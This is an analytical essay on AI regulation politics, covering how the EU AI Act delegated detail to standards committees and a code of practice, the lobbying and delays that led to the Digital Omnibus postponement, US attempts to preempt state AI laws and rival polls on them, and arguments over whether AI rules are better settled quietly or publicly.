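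The Act treats general-purpose models differently. Developers must document how they made these models, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk or change the threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who don't sign it must show the Commission by other means that they comply.

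### What organisations said they wanted

Few organisations openly opposed the broad duties. In 2020, before proposing the Act, the Commission held a public consultation that drew 1,216 contributions. Political scientists later analysed the 505 that came from identifiable organisations in the EU, about 40% of them businesses. The organisations had rated the importance of six concerns about AI, such as threats to safety and fundamental rights, and of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The table shows the average scores predicted for each group by the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important").

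| Group | Concerns about AI | Mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

On mandatory requirements, businesses scored about half a point below NGOs but well above the midpoint of 3. Their score ranged from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest commercial AI sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. Technology companies did not differ measurably from other businesses on this question, although they seemed somewhat less worried about AI.

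The half-point gap probably understates the conflict, because organisations can easily call human oversight very important before anyone has said what it involves. A bank and a trade union could both answer 5, then disagree about whether an employee must approve every refused loan or only review a sample once a month. The Act left that kind of disagreement to the standards committee. The organisations also chose to take part and knew that regulators would read their answers. In 2020, nobody was asking about general-purpose models.

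### Lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add some, and about 150 business executives responded with an open letter calling for laxer regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022, and for 86% of those held by senior Commission officials in 2023. These figures don't show whom the companies persuaded.

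In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead of binding duties for these models. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties, reserve the toughest ones for models with systemic risk, and leave the details to the code of practice. The companies had failed to remove the duties, but they could still try to influence what the duties required while the code was being drafted.

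Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes large technology companies as fighting "tooth and nail" against regulation of the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* quotes the report's conclusion that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

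The final code, published in July 2025, suggests that these advantages did not amount to control. It requires signatories to assess every model with systemic risk for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, but most other large American developers signed. Many of them already had safety policies covering some of these dangers, so signing may have required fairly little change. Discrimination is not one of the four, although developers must consider risks to fundamental rights more generally. Choosing which dangers every developer has to assess is a value judgement, and the drafters made it in a document that most voters have never heard of.

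The Commission can also give the code legal force throughout the EU without a new vote in Parliament. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* reports that in February 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain how it was deciding whether to do so.

### Who sits on the standards committee?

It is hard to find out whom JTC 21's members work for. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and under their code of conduct participants need permission to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

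| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four members.

The Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part. In January 2025, it told the campaign group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025.

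Differences in how the two counts classified consultants could explain much of the disagreement. Counting them as independents, as the questionnaire may have done, would reduce industry's share of the campaign group's sample from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified them, because its results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. Both counts may also be unrepresentative. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the LinkedIn search found fewer than half of them. Company staff and consultants also have a professional reason to advertise their membership there. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

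A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A company with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Large developers also usually have an internal policy to draw on. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting while at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page, so organisations that already have such a policy can frame the draft.

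Other groups have some influence. The committee includes representatives of trade unions, consumers and small businesses, whose organisations receive EU grants for their work on standards. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

The Commission has also resisted the industry at least once over the content of the standards. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. But the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the Act's duty on quality management, partly because it relied on a different understanding of "risk". Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not vote or draft.

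The committee's secrecy is harder to defend. Corporate Europe Observatory wants it to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI developers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable argument against excluding people with conflicts of interest, but not against publishing those conflicts. The European Ombudsman said in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important issues remained over access to the committee's minutes and membership.

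### How late standards became a case for delay

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that they would probably not be ready until 2026. The new deadline was August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt even if the committee had met it. The Council of the European Union published slides projecting delivery in the second half of that year.

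A newsletter post by adamleonsmith attributes the delay in the standards to their complexity, the need for consensus in a large and diverse committee, and requirements that no international standard covered. The Commission added to the work when it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope and level of detail. All of this could have happened without industry conspiring to delay the standards.

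In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip the formal vote if it had a positive result at the public comment stage, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics fear skipping the vote and using a smaller drafting group would weaken consensus. The delay to the standards therefore reduced some participants' say even before it affected the law.

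The first important standard, on quality management, arrived on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 15 months after the original deadline, and the standard would give companies no legal protection until the Commission approved it.

By then, the lack of standards had become the main argument for changing the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, warning in its explanation that missing standards and guidance could greatly increase the cost of compliance. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest.

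This problem was real, especially for small companies that can't afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty. But the Commission had an alternative to postponing the duties, because the Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any.

Some businesses also wanted more than extra time. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to remove the "artificial time pressure" first, and then assess whether the Act worked in practice and where to improve it. Corporate Europe Observatory had found at least two JTC 21 experts who also worked for DIGITALEUROPE. There is no evidence that they slowed the committee down, but people who stood to gain from a delay were helping to write the late standards.

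The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened that incentive, because each month of argument in the committee could have postponed the duties by another month, until the proposal's final dates applied. The adopted law uses fixed dates instead, as the trade body CCIA Europe had suggested, so slow drafting does not automatically postpone the duties.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Commission estimated that the changes could save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, a change unrelated to missing standards. The Commission thus used technical framing to weaken an AI rule, although supporters of such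 rules hope that this framing will protect them.

Consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations objected publicly. Legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the digital package to pass them before 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that duties on systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties on AI in products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The amendments also made the Act stricter in places by adding prohibited uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

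### Why did the duties on general-purpose models stay on schedule?

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change their timetable. A supporter of technical framing could point out that these duties depend on a computing threshold, while the high-risk rules deal with hiring, policing and credit, where people already argue about rights. But the EU had also treated the high-risk rules as an engineering project, and the official reason for postponing them was an unfinished technical task, so it is hard to see how a more technical presentation would have helped.

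The number of affected firms explains more. Relatively few developers train general-purpose models, and fewer use more than 10^25 FLOP to train one. Most of the largest developers are American or Chinese, so EU politicians hear fewer complaints from domestic companies. The high-risk rules affect hospitals, banks, machine makers and small software companies in every member state, and telecoms companies and small-business groups asked for more time. Colorado's broad 2024 act also fared worse than its law covering only insurers.

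This result fits slightly awkwardly with Olson's theory that small groups organise more easily, because thousands of scattered firms won the postponement. The firms already had trade associations, which may have solved the problem of organising them. Unlike OpenAI, they could also present themselves as ordinary European businesses.

Another, simpler explanation is that the code of practice was ready when the duties on general-purpose models began, while the high-risk standards were not. Appointed experts wrote the code in under a year, but JTC 21 needed agreement among national delegations. The code was itself about ten weeks late, and in July 2025 the Commission refused a request from large European companies to pause both sets of duties. Four months later, when the standards were still missing, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

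All three explanations predict the same outcome, and there is only one AI Act, so this case can't fully distinguish them. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) finds that American policy presents AI mainly in terms of innovation, EU policy in terms of trust, and Chinese policy in terms of stability, but that all three moved towards softer rules after 2024. It draws on selected policy documents, mainly about governments' own use of algorithms. Still, if rules soften under such different frames, competition and cost are more likely causes than framing.

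### Does delegation protect a rule?

The usual argument for delegation is that experts keep working when governments change. JTC 21 did keep drafting after the 2024 European elections, as the Commission's priorities shifted towards competitiveness. Once the standards are in place, the companies and auditors that have invested in them would also have reason to resist a repeal, as in the lasting reforms Patashnik studied.

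But that protection starts only when the details exist. Until then, delegation leaves the law unfinished, and its opponents can ask for a delay without attacking its aims. Trade associations could say, correctly, that nobody had yet told their members how to comply, without having to argue that biased hiring software was acceptable. If legislators had written even a crude limit on bias into the Act, opponents would have had to argue against the limit itself.

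The other reading is that delegation moves the decision to a place where industry is best represented. The membership figures give this some support, and the secrecy makes it hard for journalists or voters to object in time. Culpepper associates both conditions with quiet politics. However, companies also dominated the meetings with politicians in 2023, so keeping the details in Parliament would not have removed their advantage. The strongest evidence for this reading would be finished standards that are weaker than the Act's broad duties imply. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it will not accept whatever the committee sends.

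Delegation has also delayed enforcement. Authorities can't issue fines for breaching the postponed high-risk duties until December 2027. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had held this power for only four months, and investigating a large company can easily take longer, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use it. Orrick notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. National authorities will still have to supervise many high-risk systems, and some governments were late in choosing those authorities.

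## Should supporters of AI rules seek public attention or avoid it?

Public attention has so far done more to protect state AI rules than to get federal ones passed. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, but none of these attempts became a statute. Supporters of AI rules disagree about what to learn from this, because stopping a bad bill may take a different amount of publicity than writing a good one.

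### The attempts to override state laws

On 22 May 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, Americans were unaware of the clause at the time. The institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the clause would block laws such as Utah's, which stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users.

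The clause soon had opponents with little else in common. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) says that the group, which campaigns on children and technology, led 77 organisations in calling on congressional leaders to reject it. The group's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition that the consumer group Public Citizen also backed. Leicht also counts artists in Nashville and people who fear an AI catastrophe among the opponents. The artists had a concrete interest, because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against copying people's voices without permission.

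Senate Republicans tried to save the clause by making it a condition on funding. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure, as Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on 1 July, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates how much senators disliked it. Once the clause was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it.

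In November 2025, Republicans were looking for support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was interested in adding it to the annual defence bill. The idea again had critics on the right and the left, and it did not get into the bill.

The administration then used powers that didn't require a vote in Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed the order.

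State officials and lawyers played a larger part this time. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to a separate attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) argument that the president cannot cancel state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat state AI laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC told the commission that it could not cancel state laws either.

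The June 2026 House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models and, in exchange, require large developers to hire outside auditors. Labour, consumer and safety groups objected, as did 203 state legislators from 42 states. The legislators warned in a letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), that the technology industry would use the ban to get state measures struck down in court.

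Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would now apply to only three areas, barring states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state could keep a three-day deadline but not a 30-day one. A state law that required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident would be harder to classify as weaker or stronger.

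A floor would leave the industry with much of the problem it complains about, since states could still set different rules above it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade body's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so most of the estimate depends on that assumption.

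The number of state laws that bind AI companies is also smaller than the industry's figures suggest. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) counted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated the companies that develop or use AI. Many of the others set budgets or banned deepfakes. But one demanding law in California could affect a developer more than 30 mild ones elsewhere.

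### What the polls on preemption asked

Voters seem to reject preemption in some polls and support it in others. TechNet, which published *New Poll*, is a network of technology executives that wants a single national policy. The sponsors of several other polls had criticised the attempts to block state laws. Only one poll in the table, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, had a sponsor with no obvious side in the dispute.

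| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | A ten-year block on state regulation, in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| TechNet, June 2025 | A single national policy for developing AI models | 76% preferred it |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | A ten-year block on state regulation | 55% opposed, 18% supported |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | A block on state regulation, in a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% supported |
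| TechNet, November 2025 | A single national policy | 75% wanted it |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Who should take the lead on regulating AI | 52% federal government, 15% states, 33% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | How long states should be free to regulate | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% not at all |

These results are more consistent than they look, because someone who wants Congress to lead but wants states to act in the meantime would support a national policy in TechNet's poll and oppose the ten-year block in the other polls. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents took roughly that position. The budget clause would have stopped states from acting without setting a national standard, so TechNet asked about a policy that Congress wasn't offering.

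Some of the wording also favoured the sponsor. Common Sense Media asked whether people agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", and 81% did. TechNet reported that 68% thought states should not set security standards for AI. Its fuller summary, TechNet (2025), shows that the statement also said state and local authorities might lack the necessary knowledge, so respondents were judging two claims. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told Democrats that Donald Trump was one of the bill's main proposers before asking whether their party's leaders should support it.

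The answer options also mattered. In TechNet's November poll, 49% wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy. When Fox News asked voters in December who should oversee AI, only 24% chose Congress, while 28% chose the technology industry and 26% chose state governments.

None of these polls measures salience. About a quarter of voters were unsure in each of the Institute for Family Studies' two polls, and a third were unsure in Annenberg's. In Common Sense Media's poll, 52% said the clause made them less likely to support the budget bill, but many had probably just learned of it from the interviewer. Fewer than one in 5,000 Americans signed the petition, which had 60,000 signatures. Attention clearly rose among campaigners, state officials and journalists before the Senate voted, but there is no good evidence that it rose much among ordinary voters.

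### Leicht's case for settling rules quietly

Leicht thinks supporters of AI rules usually lose more than they gain when an issue becomes highly salient. He starts from the premise that people find it hard to see what AI is doing. Its benefits may be spread thinly through the economy as slightly faster growth, while a local layoff is easy to notice and to blame on AI. Some of the worst risks, such as misuse in biology, may give little warning. The public could therefore become very worried about the wrong things.

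Politicians then attach AI to causes they already have. Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking corporate power, so he treats AI as another case of it. Josh Hawley fits AI into his hostility to large technology companies. In Leicht's view, support for an AI bill then depends on how voters feel about unrelated issues such as prices, jobs or democratic socialism. Public attention gives a rule more political force, but it also makes the rule's content harder for supporters to control.

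This matters most for rules that do harm if legislators get them slightly wrong. Leicht includes rules for frontier developers in this group, because a heavy-handed law might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. International treaties are another example. He would settle such matters quietly, before they attract public attention, and suggests that the political funds on both sides coordinate to discourage politicians from raising them.

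Leicht's argument depends on how bad a botched AI law would be, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a quiet negotiation has a 30% chance of producing a good law worth 10 points, for an expected value of 3. A public campaign has a 60% chance of producing a law, but such laws are half good and half botched. If a botched law does 4 points of harm, the campaign's expected value is 0.6 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4), or 1.8, and the quiet negotiation is better. If a botched law is weaker but still worth 4 points, the campaign's expected value is 4.2, and the campaign is better. Leicht and his critics therefore disagree partly about whether a botched AI law is worse than none.

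He doesn't want every issue kept quiet. Large-scale redistribution after job losses would need public pressure to pass, so he advises preparing good policies before that pressure arrives. For instance, people could persuade populist politicians to call for a general rise in corporate taxes instead of a narrow tax on AI use.

Leicht also concedes that attention works very well for blocking legislation. In the numerical example, a campaign to stop a bill doesn't risk producing a botched version of it. The moratorium's opponents only had to agree that they disliked it, not on what AI rules should say. Leicht argues that their disagreements appeared once Congress turned to what the law should require.

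He also warns the industry that if companies refuse every compromise, supporters of regulation will have good reason to stir up the public, and the eventual rules may be much harsher. On this account, the possibility of public anger helps quiet negotiation, as long as supporters don't have to stir it up.

### The case for making rules public

Critics of quiet bargaining doubt that companies will compromise when few people are watching, which is the usual lesson of quiet politics. *The Public Doesn't Care About Your Tech Policy, And That's A Problem* (Stone, 2024) applies that lesson to technology. Daniel Stone spoke to nearly 100 politicians around the world and found that many agreed that more transparency and accountability were needed but hesitated to act without clear public pressure. He argues that without that pressure, reforms stall, weaken or remain symbolic.

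Stone blames advocates for some of the problem, because their jargon hides how AI affects people who want a job, a loan or a home. At the time, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named technology's effects on society as the country's most important problem. Meanwhile, the number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI grew from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024. Stone's interviews are informal evidence, and politicians may find it convenient to blame their inaction on voters. But if he is right, a quiet negotiation may produce no law at all, rather than the careful compromise Leicht hopes for.

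Stone wants advocates to connect AI rules to everyday concerns such as the cost of groceries. Leicht fears almost exactly this, since a rule that gains support from anger about prices could lose that support when prices fall.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee, a political scientist at Harvard, offer better evidence on when publicity defeats business. They discuss their book, *Billionaire Backlash*, in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026). In their account, many voters have a vague sense that governments serve large companies but rarely get a chance to act on it. A scandal gives them all the same simple story at once and makes them angry, but somebody must then turn that anger into a law before it fades.

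Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, sought public attention in 2010, when Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform. His committee had obtained about two million Goldman Sachs emails, including some in which staff called an investment they were selling to clients a "shitty deal". Within days after Levin read some of them aloud at a televised hearing, Republicans stopped blocking the bill. They still believed it went too far, but they were unwilling to defend Goldman Sachs on television.

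Europe's main privacy law, the GDPR, followed a similar course. Lobbyists were filling the draft with exceptions until June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies worked with intelligence agencies. The European Parliament was still amending the bill, so its members could respond at once, and the GDPR became one of the strictest privacy laws in the world. The Obama administration had no bill ready when the news broke, and the weak one it wrote later never passed.

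Culpepper and Taeku Lee also ran repeated survey experiments in six countries, in which they showed some respondents real news reports about corporate scandals. Those respondents consistently became more supportive of regulating companies. Stories about individual victims raised support no more than plain accounts of what the company had done, though Taeku Lee had expected them to.

Scandals often fail to build support for regulation, though. In 2015, journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had accurately predicted global warming decades earlier. In surveys, the story raised support for climate regulation among Europeans and American Democrats but not among Republicans, who already had a settled partisan view. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed its founder's character, so voters drew different lessons.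 Taeku Lee admits that the average effect of scandals on policy might be small.

Laws passed after scandals also need defending. Congress exempted more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank in 2018, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, found a partial solution in California, where public attention protected a privacy law long enough for him to make it harder to weaken. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the threat of his ballot measure pushed legislators into passing the law in 2018, and technology companies immediately began to weaken it. In 2020, he put a new measure on the ballot that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% of voters approved it.

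Culpepper expects an AI scandal to bring "big AI regulation", because most voters on both sides want more rules than politicians have given them. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Two events have provided early tests of the forecast. The Hugging Face break-in had led to new bills but no federal law by early December. The Nvidia scandal, which was easier to follow because it involved a famous executive and a suspected spy, helped to get chip controls into the reported text of the defence bill.

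### Which argument fits the preemption fights better?

Leicht is right that public attention helped most with blocking proposals. The coalition that defeated the moratorium was too divided to write a law of its own. Its victory left states free to regulate AI but didn't ensure that they would. Colorado weakened its 2024 AI act, and Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate after passing a House committee without dissent.

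Utah's June primary also suggests that Republican voters did not mind a legislator defying the White House on AI. Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, won 69.5% of the vote against a sitting state senator, though other issues may have decided the race. According to Keith, Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

Other parts of the record fit Leicht's argument less well. Over two years of publicity, the preemption proposals became more specific, not cruder, going from a ten-year block on nearly all state AI regulation to a clause about three specific duties, with exceptions for child protection and other subjects. Obernolte and Trahan drafted in private, as Leicht would recommend, but they probably had to offer audits in return for preemption because the simpler version had lost so publicly. This fits his idea that the threat of public anger makes quiet compromise possible, except that opponents had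 to carry out the threat first.

Culpepper's theory explains why the clause got so far, since the House passed it before most people knew it existed. The moratorium's defeat also shows that opponents of a business-backed proposal can win without a scandal, at least when they only need to block it. Attention was less useful against the executive order because there was no Senate vote for public pressure to influence, so opponents needed legal challenges more than petitions.

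The industry also used technical framing in the preemption fights. It talked about a "patchwork" and a "national standard", and argued that states lacked the technical knowledge to regulate AI. Its opponents talked about children and corporate power. The moratorium still drew public attention and failed, but it was unusually sweeping, and a milder proposal framed the same way might have passed.

### When may officials call a choice technical?

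Even if quiet negotiation produced better AI rules, it could still be wrong to keep voters out of the decision. Leicht says this objection troubles him deeply. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. He asks for low salience at least until the run-up to the next presidential election, and describes this as a way to gain time, not to prevent public participation.

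This is a reasonable account of how representative government normally works, since legislators settle thousands of questions that never come up in an election campaign. Publicity also doesn't guarantee an informed decision, as the rival polls on SB 1047 showed, and a public campaign that misleads voters gives them little real control.

But voters can judge a decision afterwards only if they can tell that someone made one. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous task in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. Measuring that rate is technical work, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a value judgement, because people who agree on every fact could still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits. If officials present both the measurement and the judgement as engineering, voters see a test result and have no reason to ask who decided what rate was acceptable.

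Some decisions, such as letting a company publish a model's weights, are also hard to reverse at the next election. Leicht wants political funds to help keep AI out of politics, which goes further than letting legislators work undisturbed. A representative can use her own judgement and choose not to campaign on AI, but a fund that spends money to discourage her from raising it is limiting what voters will hear.

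Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) argues that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing it would defeat its purpose. An official could openly say, "Engineers will design this test because legislators would do it badly." She could also defend keeping the questions in a biological weapons test secret, since publishing them might help an attacker. But she could not announce, "We are calling the acceptable level of risk technical so that you won't notice us choosing it." Technical framing therefore passes Kant's test when it describes the work accurately, but not when it succeeds only because people misunderstand what officials are deciding.

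The budget clause is a mixed case. Its supporters had arguments they could make in public, about China and conflicting state laws. But they put a ten-year limit on state AI rules into a huge tax and spending bill, and support collapsed once people noticed.

Legislators can delegate technical work without hiding the political choice. They can vote on how much risk to allow, leave the measurement to experts, and set a date for voting again. Under the June 2026 draft, the audit duties and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, voters could have judged the arrangement in the 2028 presidential election, before it expired. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" and thought even that was too long to stop states from responding to new risks.
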